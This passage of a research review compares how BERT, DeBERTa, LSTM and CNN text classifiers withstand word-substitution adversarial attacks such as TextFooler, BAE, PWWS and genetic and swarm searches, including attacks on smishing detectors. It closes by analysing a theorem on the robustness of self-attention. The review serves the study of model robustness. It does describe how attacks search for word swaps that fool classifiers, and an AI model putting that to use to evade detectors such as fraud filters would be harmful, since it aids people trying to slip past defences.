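| Yelp (100) | 85 / 85 / 95 | 36 / 28 / 27 | 23 / 20 / 31 |
| IMDB (100) | 81 / 82 / 85 | 31 / 20 / 32 | 23 / 22 / 46 |
| MR (1,067) | 76.7 / 81.2 / 85.3 | 21.2 / 25.5 / 30.7 | 20.8 / 24.2 / 44.1 |
| MPQA (1,060) | 89.1 / 89.4 / 90.7 | 48.8 / 48.5 / 36.2 | 44.4 / 45.7 / 43.9 |
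| Subj (1,000) | 91.3 / 91.9 / 97.0 | 58.9 / 58.5 / 69.5 | 51.0 / 50.2 / 77.2 |
| TREC (500) | 93.2 / 90.2 / 97.6 | 47.6 / 42.4 / 42.8 | 29.6 / 32.4 / 37.2 |

Under TextFooler, BERT has a clear lead in accuracy only on Subj, a test of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, and a smaller lead on MR. On Amazon and Yelp it is level with WordLSTM and below WordCNN. On MPQA, a set of positive and negative opinion phrases about three words long, it is 12 points below both. The attack's success rates look worse for BERT because it had more correct answers to lose. They are higher for BERT than for either older model on Amazon, Yelp, MPQA and TREC. On MPQA, they are 45.2% for WordCNN, 45.8% for WordLSTM and 60.0% for BERT.

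The Amazon, Yelp and IMDB results are weak evidence for either side. Each test set has only 100 sentences, so the one-point differences between BERT and WordLSTM on Amazon and Yelp each represent a single sentence. Jin and colleagues also used different data under the same names. The "IMDB" texts here average 18 words instead of 215, and the models trained on only 900 of them. But MPQA has more than a thousand test phrases, so chance can't explain a 12-point gap there.

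The word vectors may be a better explanation. Jin and colleagues initialised their older models with GloVe vectors, while Garg and Ramakrishnan used counter-fitted vectors, the kind TextFooler uses to find similar words as replacements. Each swap would therefore have changed the input to Garg and Ramakrishnan's WordCNNs and WordLSTMs relatively little. BERT has its own input vectors, so it would not have this protection.

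The BAE results fit this explanation. BAE, which doesn't look for replacements in counter-fitted vectors, did more damage than TextFooler to WordCNN on all seven datasets and to WordLSTM on six, but less damage to BERT on six. BERT therefore leads under BAE on every dataset except MPQA. However, BAE's replacements come from BERT itself, which may make them less effective against a BERT victim. This comparison could therefore be biased towards BERT, just as the TextFooler comparison may be biased against it.

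BERT still did best on six datasets when BAE could also insert a word next to each one it replaced. It scored 58.5% on Subj, against about 30% for the LSTM and CNN, and was again slightly behind on MPQA.

### Stronger searches shrink BERT's lead

Zang and colleagues compared BERT with a bidirectional LSTM in 2019, combining three sources of replacements with different searches. For each dataset they attacked 1,000 texts that the victim had labelled correctly, each 10 to 100 words long, and threw out results with more than 25% of the words changed. The table gives success rates for the LSTM and then BERT, so the lower number belongs to the more robust model:

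| Replacements | Search | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors + language model | greedy | 80.9 / 62.5 | 69.0 / 56.2 | 47.7 / 42.4 |
| WordNet | greedy | 87.2 / 73.0 | 73.3 / 64.6 | 57.7 / 52.7 |
| HowNet | greedy | 95.2 / 80.5 | 87.7 / 74.8 | 70.4 / 66.3 |
| Word vectors + language model | swarm | 96.9 / 93.6 | 78.5 / 74.4 | 50.9 / 53.1 |
| WordNet | swarm | 98.7 / 96.2 | 79.2 / 80.9 | 61.8 / 62.6 |
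| HowNet | swarm | 100.0 / 98.7 | 93.8 / 91.2 | 73.4 / 78.9 |

With greedy search, BERT is harder to fool in all nine comparisons, by 14 to 18 points on IMDB and 9 to 13 on SST-2. With the swarm, its lead never exceeds about four points, and on SNLI it is the easier target with all three sources of words. The genetic search gave similar results. With WordNet synonyms, it fooled BERT on 78.4% of SST-2 sentences and the LSTM on 73.0%. (The genetic results for HowNet are identical to those in another row of the published table, probably a misprint, so they are left out here.)

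As in Yoo and colleagues' experiment on MR, the longer search finds adversarial texts that fool the classifier but that the greedy search misses. Much of BERT's advantage in Jin and colleagues' results may therefore arise because such texts are harder to find, not because they don't exist. Yang and colleagues' results count against this as a full explanation, since on MR and IMDB BERT kept a lead of 7 to 12 points under the swarm search and was ahead even when they tested every one-word change. However, they allowed only five replacements per word, while Zang and colleagues' HowNet lists averaged 11 to 14.

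### The comparison in 2026

Under recent attacks on the same types of model, BERT is still mostly more robust, especially when the attacker has few queries. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks that use only the victim model's predicted label and at most 100 queries per text. All eight fooled BERT less often than WordLSTM on each of five datasets, but the margin varied widely. The paper's own attack, the strongest in most cases, succeeded on 16.8% of Yelp reviews against WordLSTM and 9.7% against BERT, compared with 50.6% and 47.5% on MR.

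Newer or larger models weren't always more robust than BERT. The smaller DistilBERT was harder to fool than BERT on four of the five datasets under that attack. Google's Gemma 3, which classified the texts without training on the task, was easier to fool than both BERT and WordLSTM on all five. On MR, the attack succeeded against it 62.2% of the time.

Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, used three attacks that see the victim's scores: BAE, a new genetic attack, and A2T, a fast attack that replaces words with neighbours in counter-fitted vectors. Accuracies are again in the order WordCNN / WordLSTM / BERT:

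| Attack | MR | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76.8 / 77.9 / 84.2 | 91.6 / 91.6 / 95.1 |
| BAE | 27.6 / 25.0 / 36.5 | 73.9 / 73.5 / 81.6 |
| A2T | 44.3 / 38.6 / 59.8 | 82.2 / 77.5 / 82.9 |
| Genetic | 5.8 / 7.0 / 19.5 | 56.9 / 62.1 / 73.2 |

BERT has the highest accuracy under attack in every comparison, but on AG News its lead over WordCNN shrinks from almost four points before the attack to less than one point under A2T. A2T succeeds slightly more often against BERT on that dataset, with a success rate of 12.9% compared with 10.2% against WordCNN.

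BERT does much better than the older models under the genetic attack on both datasets. Singh and colleagues report an average of only 133 queries per MR sentence against BERT and about 90 against the older models, while the swarm search in Yoo and colleagues' experiment needed about 2,000 for its successful attacks on BERT. A shorter search has less chance of finding the combinations that fool BERT, which may explain the apparent conflict with Zang and colleagues' results.

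### Does clean accuracy predict robustness?

Jin and colleagues suggested that models with higher clean accuracy are generally harder to attack, citing BERT's lead over WordCNN. This relationship would be useful because clean accuracy is much easier to measure than robustness. Their suggestion fits the order of the three models on the samples they attacked from MR, IMDB and Yelp, and BERT's lead on AG News and Fake News.

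The sizes of the gaps under attack match the differences in clean accuracy less closely. On IMDB, WordLSTM and BERT differ by only 1.1 points in clean accuracy but by more than 13 points after the attack. On Yelp, Jin and colleagues also measured accuracy on the full test set. WordLSTM scored slightly higher than BERT there (96.6% against 96.1%), but BERT's accuracy under attack was three times WordLSTM's.

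In Garg and Ramakrishnan's TextFooler results, higher clean accuracy does not predict higher accuracy after an attack. BERT has higher clean accuracy than both the LSTM and the CNN on all seven datasets, but higher after-attack accuracy in only seven of those 14 comparisons. On SNLI, Yang and colleagues' BERT was six points more accurate than their LSTM but easier to fool with every attack method they tested.

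All of these comparisons change the type of model along with its accuracy. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained four models on SST-2 that differ in design but have almost the same clean accuracy, and compared them with BERT. The simplest, a bag-of-words model, ignores word order. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Genetic attack success | BAE success |
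|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 81.4 | 57.0 | 69.7 |
| LSTM | 81.7 | 60.0 | 68.3 |
| Three-layer transformer | 82.1 | 73.0 | 74.3 |
| CNN | 82.5 | 62.0 | 71.0 |
| BERT-base | 92.7 | 41.0 | 61.5 |

BERT is ten points more accurate than the others and the hardest to fool, as the rule predicts. The other four are within about one point of each other in accuracy, but the genetic attack's success rate against them ranges from 57% to 73%. Small differences in that rate mean little because the attack covered only 100 sentences. However, the small transformer did worst under both this attack and BAE, which covered 872 sentences, so using a transformer isn't enough to make a classifier as robust as BERT.

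Two models of the same type can differ widely in robustness. In an early poster, *How Vulnerable are Pre-trained Language Models?*, Chen, Ji and Evans ran the genetic attack on two versions each of an LSTM and BERT trained on film reviews. All four had clean accuracies between 88.3% and 89.7%. They attacked the first version of each model on the same reviews used to validate it during training, and the attack succeeded on 93.5% of them against the LSTM and 45.5% against BERT. For the second versions, they used separate reviews for validation and attack, and the success rates fell to 36.75% and 27.0%. BERT was more robust than the LSTM in both versions, but the second LSTM was harder to fool than the first BERT.

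Chen and colleagues thought the second versions might have done better because those models were less confident in their predictions. The way the researchers defined a successful attack would amplify this effect, since the victim model had to give the wrong label a probability of at least 70%. If it predicted the wrong label with a lower probability, the attack counted as a failure.

Accuracy and robustness can also move in opposite directions within a single architecture. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) compares a BERT classifier fine-tuned directly on its target dataset with one first fine-tuned on a different dataset. In one such comparison, the extra fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 78.0% to 80.8%, but it also raised the A2T attack's success rate from 25.4% to 33.0%. TextFooler's success rate fell slightly, from 66.7% to 64.1%.

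## BERT and DeBERTa against LSTM and CNN in one attack toolkit

Chen and Ji attacked an LSTM, a CNN, BERT-base and DeBERTa-base with the TextAttack toolkit at its default settings. Their results compare the four architectures more directly than any of the studies above, which used attacks built in different ways and did not include DeBERTa. Chen and Ji propose a form of adversarial training and use the base models only as a starting point, so they discuss these models very little.

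The CNN and the one-directional LSTM have one layer each. Chen and Ji lowercased all texts, tuned each model's training settings by hand for the best clean accuracy, and trained each model once. Their after-attack figures correspond to whole numbers of examples out of the full test sets, which contain 1,821 sentences for SST-2 and 500 questions for TREC.

### A different winner on each dataset

All figures are accuracies in per cent:

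| Dataset | Attack | LSTM | CNN | BERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | none | 84.40 | 84.18 | 91.32 | 94.18 |
| | TextFooler | 5.05 | 1.98 | 4.72 | 5.22 |
| | PWWS | 11.64 | 8.29 | 11.70 | 14.17 |
| IMDB | none | 88.03 | 88.63 | 91.71 | 93.80 |
| | TextFooler | 0.16 | 3.72 | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| | PWWS | 0.29 | 4.36 | 7.08 | 7.04 |
| AG News | none | 91.08 | 91.32 | 93.59 | 93.62 |
| | TextFooler | 45.00 | 8.74 | 11.84 | 12.12 |
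| | PWWS | 54.53 | 18.86 | 32.34 | 31.30 |
| TREC | none | 90.80 | 91.20 | 97.40 | 96.40 |
| | TextFooler | 44.40 | 45.20 | 37.60 | 39.00 |
| | PWWS | 54.40 | 54.20 | 51.60 | 52.80 |

Under TextFooler, DeBERTa is the most robust model on SST-2, BERT on IMDB, the LSTM on AG News and the CNN on TREC. The top model on each dataset is the same under PWWS, except on TREC, where the LSTM beats the CNN by one question.

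Some of these leads are too small to be meaningful. On SST-2, DeBERTa still classified 95 sentences correctly after TextFooler, compared with 92 for the LSTM and 86 for BERT. Under PWWS, BERT classified one more sentence correctly than the LSTM. Only the CNN was clearly weaker on this dataset, with 36 sentences classified correctly after TextFooler.

On IMDB, the LSTM lost almost all its accuracy under both attacks, and the other three models did only slightly better. Chen and Ji suspect the length of the reviews is the cause, because a longer text offers more chances to find a damaging change.

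The LSTM and CNN have their clearest advantage over BERT and DeBERTa on TREC. Their clean accuracy is at least five points lower, but their accuracy under TextFooler is five to eight points higher. The attack succeeds 61% of the time against BERT and 60% against DeBERTa, but 51% against the LSTM and 50% against the CNN. Under this attack, BERT classifies 38 fewer questions correctly than the CNN, a gap that chance would not easily produce. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's TextFooler results on TREC, the CNN is also about five points ahead of BERT, but the LSTM has no such lead. Under PWWS, the gaps in accuracy shrink to less than three points.

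All four models do far better on TREC than on film reviews, probably because TextFooler skips stop words such as "who" and "where". The first word of a question often shows whether the answer is a person, a place or a number.

PWWS lowered accuracy less than TextFooler did in all 16 comparisons, but the difference varied by model. On the same AG News items, BERT kept 20.5 points more accuracy under PWWS than under TextFooler, while the CNN kept only 10.1 points more. BERT's lead over the CNN was 3 points under TextFooler and 13.5 under PWWS.

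### DeBERTa is hardly more robust than BERT

DeBERTa's clean accuracy is 2.9 points higher than BERT's on SST-2 and 2.1 points higher on IMDB. The two models are level on AG News, and BERT is one point higher on TREC. After the attacks, the difference across the eight comparisons ranges from 1.0 point in BERT's favor to 2.5 points in DeBERTa's, with DeBERTa ahead by about half a point on average.

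DeBERTa classifies ordinary text better than BERT, but this advantage doesn't carry over to attacked text, most clearly on IMDB. DeBERTa's accuracy there is two points higher than BERT's before the attack and one point lower under TextFooler. The attack's success rate is 97.0% against DeBERTa and 95.8% against BERT. DeBERTa compares best with BERT on SST-2 under PWWS, where it still classifies 45 more sentences correctly, close to its lead before the attack.

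### The LSTM on AG News

The strangest result in the table is the LSTM's 45.0% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, almost four times that of either transformer. Jin and colleagues' WordLSTM kept only 3.8% on the same dataset, while their BERT kept 12.5%, close to the 11.8% that Chen and Ji report. The toolkit's TextFooler also accepts less similar replacements than the original attack, so the newer LSTM figure should have been lower than the older one.

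A misprint is unlikely, since the LSTM leads the CNN by about 36 points under both attacks. Chen and Ji also ranked the words of each text by their influence on the prediction, before and after the attack, and measured how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 meaning identical rankings. On AG News under TextFooler, the agreement was 0.76 for the LSTM, 0.60 for DeBERTa, 0.55 for the CNN and 0.39 for BERT, so the altered texts do seem to have disturbed this LSTM less.

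The vocabulary could be a reason. Removing rare words left the LSTM with 21,821 words for AG News. The model can't use the meaning of a replacement outside this vocabulary, so many different replacements may have the same effect. But the CNN had the same vocabulary and fell to 8.7%, and the LSTM lost nearly all its accuracy on IMDB, where the same frequency threshold applied.

Reading in only one direction doesn't explain the result either. In the 2019 synonym-encoding experiments, a one-directional LSTM did worse than a CNN on AG News under PWWS. In Singh and colleagues' results on the same dataset, the LSTM was never more than about five points ahead of the CNN. No other study has found a lead close to 36 points.

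The cause may therefore lie in this particular trained LSTM. It may have been so confident that changing a single word hardly moved its probabilities. TextFooler and PWWS use those probabilities to guide their search, so they could have missed many damaging changes and made the model look robust. Training the LSTM several times would show whether the result is typical. Running the original model on texts that had fooled another model would test whether the attacks had missed its weaknesses.

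The CNN's figure on this dataset isn't stable either. In an appendix, Chen and Ji describe five variants of the CNN in which groups of similar words share a learned weight. TextFooler cut these variants' accuracy on AG News to between 1.2% and 1.9%, compared with 8.7% for the ordinary CNN and 1.5% for Jin and colleagues' WordCNN. All of these models had a clean accuracy of about 91%. So small changes in a CNN's design can shift its accuracy under attack by more than the three-point gap between the CNN and BERT.

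The 45.0% figure is weak evidence that LSTMs in general resist attacks on news items. Without it, the older models have a sizeable lead under TextFooler and PWWS only on TREC.

### Five more attacks on SST-2

Chen and Ji ran five further attacks on the SST-2 models. Three are familiar: the genetic attack, the particle swarm with HowNet words, and BAE. The improved genetic attack can replace the word in one position more than once. CLARE masks part of the text and fills the gap with a suggestion from RoBERTa, a version of BERT that its developers pretrained for longer and on more text. The table gives after-attack accuracies in per cent:

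| Attack | LSTM | CNN | BERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 20.26 | 20.32 | 32.24 | 37.12 |
| Improved genetic | 9.83 | 7.85 | 9.72 | 12.19 |
| HowNet + swarm | 5.88 | 5.60 | 6.26 | 6.75 |
| CLARE | 3.02 | 1.48 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| BAE | 36.52 | 37.12 | 35.31 | 38.61 |

The transformers have a large lead only under the genetic attack, where BERT is 12 points ahead of the older models and DeBERTa is 17 points ahead. Under the improved genetic attack, BERT and the LSTM are level again. The default attacks can differ in which words they permit as well as how they search, so either difference could explain why BERT loses its lead.

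The particle swarm attack succeeded against about 93% of the sentences that each model had classified correctly. The four success rates differ by half a point, so the transformers' small lead in accuracy after the attack comes from their higher clean accuracy. Zang and colleagues obtained similar rates on SST-2 with the same substitute words and search method.

CLARE reverses the order, leaving the LSTM with 55 correctly classified sentences and DeBERTa with ten. But CLARE's success rate is between 96% and 99% against all four models, so the LSTM has little practical advantage.

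In Chen and Ji's results, BERT has the lowest accuracy of the four models after BAE, whereas in Garg and Ramakrishnan's experiments with the same attack on similar film-review sentences, it beat the LSTM by about 20 points. Chen and Ji report a BAE success rate of 61.3% against BERT, 56.7% against the LSTM and 55.9% against the CNN. In the *Double Perturbation* experiments, also on SST-2, the rate against BERT was almost identical, but the rates against the LSTM and CNN were 12 to 15 points higher, so the attack succeeded least often against BERT.

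With TextFooler on AG News, BERT's result also matched the earlier study, while the LSTM's did not. This is probably because fine-tuned BERT-base models usually start from the same published weights. Each team designs its own LSTM or CNN and trains everything above the word vectors from scratch, so two models with the same name may have little in common.

Across the 13 combinations of attack and dataset, BERT keeps more accuracy than the LSTM in five and more than the CNN in nine. DeBERTa keeps more than the LSTM in eight and more than the CNN in nine. These counts treat a lead of one sentence the same as a lead of 17 points, but they are much more mixed than the results of Jin and colleagues' classification experiments, where BERT outperformed WordCNN and WordLSTM in every case.

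Giving the attacker more freedom can remove the differences in robustness between models. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that can delete words as well as replace them, and that develops several altered versions of a text in parallel. Its success rate was over 99% against a bidirectional LSTM, BERT and an adversarially trained RoBERTa model.

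### BERT and an LSTM in identical search spaces

Under default settings, each attack uses its own substitute words and constraints. Yoo and colleagues avoided this problem in their search experiments, also run in TextAttack. They tested ten search procedures, each with three sources of substitute words, against BERT-base and an LSTM on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 MR sentences. The LSTM was easier to fool in all 60 matched comparisons.

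The table covers three of the ten searches. Beam search tries every permitted replacement at each step and carries the eight most damaging versions forward. The figures are success rates in per cent, for the LSTM and then BERT:

| Replacements | Search | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours | deletion ranking | 49.1 / 33.7 | 36.2 / 17.0 |
| | beam | 53.5 / 42.7 | 38.6 / 21.8 |
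| | swarm | 54.9 / 47.2 | 39.0 / 21.8 |
| WordNet | deletion ranking | 75.3 / 54.3 | 72.0 / 54.0 |
| | beam | 82.3 / 67.3 | 76.0 / 65.8 |
| | swarm | 84.4 / 74.9 | 76.6 / 65.4 |
| HowNet | deletion ranking | 95.2 / 91.9 | 80.2 / 53.6 |
| | beam | 98.6 / 95.6 | 88.8 / 81.2 |
| | swarm | 98.8 / 96.6 | 89.0 / 82.4 |

BERT's lead is smallest on Yelp with HowNet words, where nearly every attack succeeds against both models. On MR with HowNet words, much of its lead depended on the weaker search.

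With counter-fitted neighbours on MR, a better search barely changes BERT's lead over the LSTM, which is 19 points under deletion ranking and 17 under the swarm. Beam search, the genetic algorithm and the swarm all reach a success rate of 21.8% against BERT, and between 38.6% and 39.0% against the LSTM. Three such different searches would be unlikely to agree this closely unless they had found nearly every sentence that these replacements could break. BERT's advantage here seems to be that fewer damaging texts exist, not that they are harder to find.

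The BERTScore filter might have favoured BERT, but it can't account for BERT's whole advantage. For attacks using counter-fitted or HowNet words, Yoo and colleagues required a minimum BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts using vectors from a BERT-type model. A text that passes this filter may therefore look nearly unchanged to BERT. The WordNet attacks used a different sentence encoder, and BERT still led by 9.5 to 21.6 points in all 20 of those comparisons.

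These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and Ji. At its core, TextFooler also ranks words by deletion and replaces them with counter-fitted neighbours, and MR and SST-2 are similar datasets. Yet this method fooled BERT about half as often as the LSTM in one study (17.0% against 36.2%) and about as often in the other (94.8% against 94.0%).

The similarity thresholds are the most likely reason. Yoo and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old word and the new one, while the toolkit's default TextFooler requires only 0.5. BERT appears to be more robust than an LSTM to close synonyms, but the difference disappears when the attack can also use loosely related words. TextFooler also cuts both models to about 5% accuracy, which leaves little room for a difference between them. The two studies used different datasets and LSTMs, so comparing them isn't a controlled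 test of the threshold.

In the search benchmark, Yoo and colleagues also attacked the LSTM only on sentiment classification. They attacked BERT but not the LSTM on SNLI's sentence pairs, and they didn't test topic or question classification. Their 60 comparisons therefore can't show whether BERT's weaker results on SNLI and TREC would hold under stricter constraints.

### Newer results for BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa

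Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, fine-tuned a wider range of transformers and attacked them on all 1,821 SST-2 test sentences, again with TextAttack's default settings. Their paper proposes a defence, but the figures below are for models without it. Qwen2.5-0.5B is a small generative language model from Alibaba. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Model | Parameters | Clean | TextFooler | PWWS |
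|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 million | 92.09 | 6.32 | 13.78 |
| RoBERTa-base | 124 million | 94.84 | 5.88 | 14.61 |
| DeBERTaV3-base | 184 million | 95.50 | 12.96 | 23.50 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 435 million | 96.54 | 9.88 | 22.19 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 494 million | 93.47 | 5.66 | 16.91 |

BERT's accuracy under TextFooler is 6.3% here, close to the earlier results of 4.7% in Chen and Ji's study and 6.6% in a benchmark by Wang and Lin (2025), *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*. RoBERTa is almost three percentage points more accurate than BERT on clean text but no more robust to TextFooler. Qwen2.5 is no better under that attack either, despite having more than four times as many parameters as BERT.

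DeBERTaV3-base resisted both TextFooler and PWWS better than BERT. Under TextFooler, it still classified 236 sentences correctly, compared with 115 for BERT. TextFooler's success rate was 86.4% against DeBERTaV3-base and 93.1% against BERT, and PWWS's was 75.4% and 85.0%. TextFooler also needed more queries against DeBERTaV3-base, averaging 108 per sentence compared with 87 for BERT.

Chen and Ji found no such advantage over BERT under TextFooler, but they tested the original DeBERTa rather than DeBERTaV3. Both versions use the same attention mechanism, so attention probably doesn't explain the extra robustness. Model size doesn't explain it well either, because the larger DeBERTaV3 was three points less accurate under TextFooler than the smaller one. A direct test would have to attack both versions in the same experiment.

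Wang and colleagues didn't test an LSTM or a CNN, but Chen and Ji did, using the same test set and attack. Comparing the two studies would put DeBERTaV3-base about 8 points ahead of the LSTM and 11 ahead of the CNN. Their BERT results agree closely, which makes the comparison more credible, but the older models' results have varied too much from team to team to rely on the exact margins.

These figures vary more with the dataset than with the transformer. When Wang and colleagues also ran TextFooler against BERT-base on five other datasets, the model's accuracy fell to 2.3% on pairs of possible paraphrases, 4.0% on customer reviews and 5.4% on MR, but only to 20.8% on an entailment dataset and 25.3% on Subj. These results for one architecture span 23 points, compared with about seven points between the transformers on SST-2.

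### Fraudulent text messages

Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, compared three models on smishing, which is phishing by text message. The oldest type combines a CNN with a bidirectional LSTM and reads whole words. The other two, mBERT (a version of BERT pretrained on 104 languages) and XLM-RoBERTa, are multilingual transformers. The researchers trained and tested all three on 27,037 messages in English and Swahili, of which only 356 were fraudulent.

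One of the three attacks disguises characters, for example by replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Another inserts or removes spaces and changes punctuation. The third translates key phrases from English into Swahili or the reverse. None of them substitutes synonyms, but the translation attack is the closest to a word-level attack because it replaces words and is meant to preserve the message. Google's Gemini generated the altered messages at three levels of intensity.

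The table gives F1 scores at the highest intensity. F1 combines the share of fraudulent messages that a model catches with the share of flagged messages that are fraudulent. A perfect score is 1.

| Attack | CNN + LSTM | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.897 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| translated phrases | 0.656 | 0.918 | 0.905 |
| disguised characters | 0.460 | 0.800 | 0.734 |
| spacing and punctuation | 0.250 | 0.639 | 0.621 |

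After translation, the older network's F1 score fell by 27%, mBERT's by 3% and XLM-RoBERTa's by 5%. The transformers had an obvious advantage because they were pretrained on many languages. Chiuseni and colleagues attribute the transformers' results to similar internal vectors for a phrase and its translation, whereas the older network got most of its information about fraud from fewer than 300 fraudulent training messages. This test measures how well a model handles two languages more than how well it resists synonym substitution.

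The attacks also differed between the models. Gemini altered messages for the older network without information about its predictions, but for the transformers it changed only the three, six or ten tokens with the highest attention weights. Chiuseni and colleagues targeted these tokens because untargeted changes had reduced the transformers' F1 by less than 3% at every intensity in preliminary tests. Those tests more closely match the older network's conditions and suggest an even larger gap between the two kinds of model.

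Unlike TextFooler, neither version keeps trying replacements until the label changes. The results therefore show how the detectors handle a message that someone has disguised once without first testing it against the detector. They also rest on only about 71 fraudulent test messages. The older network's losses are too large for a few messages to explain, but the gap of about 0.01 between mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa on translated phrases could come from one or two.

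## What self-attention, recurrence and convolution contribute

A transformer without pretraining is a fairer test of self-attention than BERT. In *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) attacked such a transformer, as well as pretrained BERT and a bidirectional LSTM.

The unpretrained transformer follows BERT's design but has only three layers because the researchers had limited labelled data to train it on. The LSTM also has an attention layer, which weights the states at each position before the final classification. On Yelp reviews, clean accuracy was 93.7% for BERT, 90.7% for the LSTM and 87.3% for the unpretrained transformer. The researchers attacked 100 reviews that all three models labelled correctly, so these differences in accuracy don't affect the attack success rates.

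### One-word attacks on a transformer without pretraining

Each attack replaces a single word. The synonym attack goes through the review from the first word and tries every synonym on a list. The greedy attack blanks out each word in turn to find the one that most affects the prediction, then tries words from the whole vocabulary in its place. A constrained version looks for the replacement that least changes the vector for the whole sentence. Two further attacks pick the word with the highest or lowest attention score. The table gives success rates in per cent:

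| Attack | LSTM | BERT | BERT without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Synonym list | 27 | 6 | 15 |
| Lowest attention score | 16 | 11 | 32 |
| Highest attention score | 62 | 17 | 35 |
| Greedy | 79 | 52 | 53 |
| Greedy, constrained | 78 | 50 | 53 |

Under the greedy attack, the LSTM is 27 points easier to fool than BERT and 26 points easier to fool than the unpretrained transformer, so pretraining seems to add almost no robustness to this attack. Under the synonym attack, the LSTM is 21 points easier to fool than BERT and 12 points easier to fool than the unpretrained transformer, so a little over half of the gap remains without pretraining.

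With 100 reviews, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. The 26-point gap under the greedy attack is much too large to be due to chance. The 12-point gap under the synonym attack is only about twice its standard error, so the true share of BERT's advantage that appears without pretraining could be anywhere from almost none to all.

The greedy attack is also a poor measure of robustness to synonym substitution, since it can replace "good" with "bad". Even with the constraint, human raters chose the original label for only 69% of the texts altered to fool BERT and 52% of those altered to fool the LSTM.

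The attention-based attacks are harder to compare across models. In the LSTM, the attention scores directly weight the states that the classifier reads, so the word with the highest score is likely to be decisive. For BERT, Hsieh and colleagues used scores from the first of 12 layers, which are less closely tied to the final decision. Scores from the last layer were even less useful, with an attack success rate below 10%. When the attack targeted the word with the lowest score, it fooled the unpretrained transformer twice as often as the LSTM.

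The LSTM and the unpretrained model probably differ in depth and tokenization as well as attention. In *Double Perturbation*, a three-layer transformer was easier to fool than an LSTM with almost the same clean accuracy, but those attacks could change several words in a sentence. Attention may help a model withstand one substitution but not several, although the two experiments also used different datasets and LSTMs.

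Hsieh and colleagues also compared the LSTM with BERT on MultiNLI's sentence pairs, where the unpretrained transformer did not reach satisfactory accuracy. The greedy attack succeeded on 95% of pairs against the LSTM and 75% against BERT. With synonyms, the figures were 63% and 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. They made a second comparison without BERT's kind of pretraining in machine translation, where the attack changed at most three words of the input to try to force a chosen word into the translation. It succeeded on 27.5% of sentences against an LSTM and 10.5% against a transformer, but the transformer had six layers and the LSTM two.

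### Why attention might contain a change

In self-attention, every position reads every word, so a change to one word might be expected to disturb everything. Hsieh and colleagues argue that most attention scores in fact barely move. Let x_1, …, x_n be the vectors that enter one attention layer. Before softmax, the score between words i and j is

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ x_j

where W_Q and W_K are the learned matrices for queries and keys. Suppose an attack moves x_j to x_j + Δ, where Δ has length at most δ. Each other word i then has only one score that changes, and it changes by

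s′_ij − s_ij = x_iᵀ z, with z = W_Q W_Kᵀ Δ

The length of z is at most Cδ, where C is the product of the norms of the two matrices (the most that each can stretch a vector). Now assume that the other words' vectors are spread uniformly over the unit sphere in d dimensions. The bound follows in three steps:

1. A uniform distribution on the sphere is the same in every direction, so x_iᵀ z has the same distribution as the length of z times x₁, the first coordinate of a random unit vector.
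2. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so E[x₁²] = 1/d.
3. By Jensen's inequality, the average of |x₁| is at most the square root of the average of x₁², so E|x₁| ≤ 1/√d.

Together these give

E|s′_ij − s_ij| ≤ Cδ/√d

The published proof reaches the same bound by incorrectly taking the average of a coordinate to be 1/√d in size. That average is zero because positive and negative values cancel out. The theorem is still correct, as the steps above show.

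For BERT-base, d is 768, so if C and δ are both 1, the expected change in a score is at most 1/√768, or about 0.036. An increase of that size would raise an attention weight of 0.200 to about 0.206. The effect is small because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

Hsieh and colleagues contrast this with a simple recurrent network, in which each state depends on the one before:

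z_i = σ(A x_i + B z_{i−1})

In an LSTM, changing word j alters the state at j and every later state. To check their explanation, researchers measured how far each model's vectors moved when the constrained greedy attack changed one word. The average shift was 0.83 times the original vectors' length in the LSTM and 0.56 times in BERT.

These measurements agree with the theory but don't isolate the effect of attention, because the 0.56 figure is for the pretrained BERT. The attack also flipped the LSTM's label more often, and a flipped label usually requires a larger shift. In BERT, the change affected few positions after the first layer but gradually spread to the whole text in later layers.

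### What the theorem leaves out

Words with related meanings have similar vectors, so real word vectors are not spread uniformly over a unit sphere. Training also adjusts the query and key matrices so that some pairs of words score highly. The words that attend most to the attacked word may be the ones whose scores change most.

The theorem also assumes vectors of length 1, but BERT's are longer. BERT rescales them with layer normalization, which puts them on an ellipsoid whose size grows with √d (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023, *How Smooth Is Attention?*). If the learned scaling factors are 1, each vector has a length of about 27.7. The bound then becomes Cδ, so the example's 0.036 becomes 1, and high dimension no longer gives any protection. If the attack moves a word's vector by a fixed proportion of its length, δ grows as well. BERT divides its attention scores by a constant, and its learned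 matrices may be small enough to keep the changes modest, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

Even if no score changed at all, the attacked word would still affect the output. The layer's output for word i is a weighted sum of value vectors, Σ_j a_ij W_V x_j. With the weights held fixed, moving x_j by Δ changes this output by

a_ij W_V Δ

In a 20-word sentence with equal weights, each position receives 5% of the change, but a position that gives the attacked word a weight of 0.5 receives half. The theorem does not cover this term, which is largest for the words the model relies on most.

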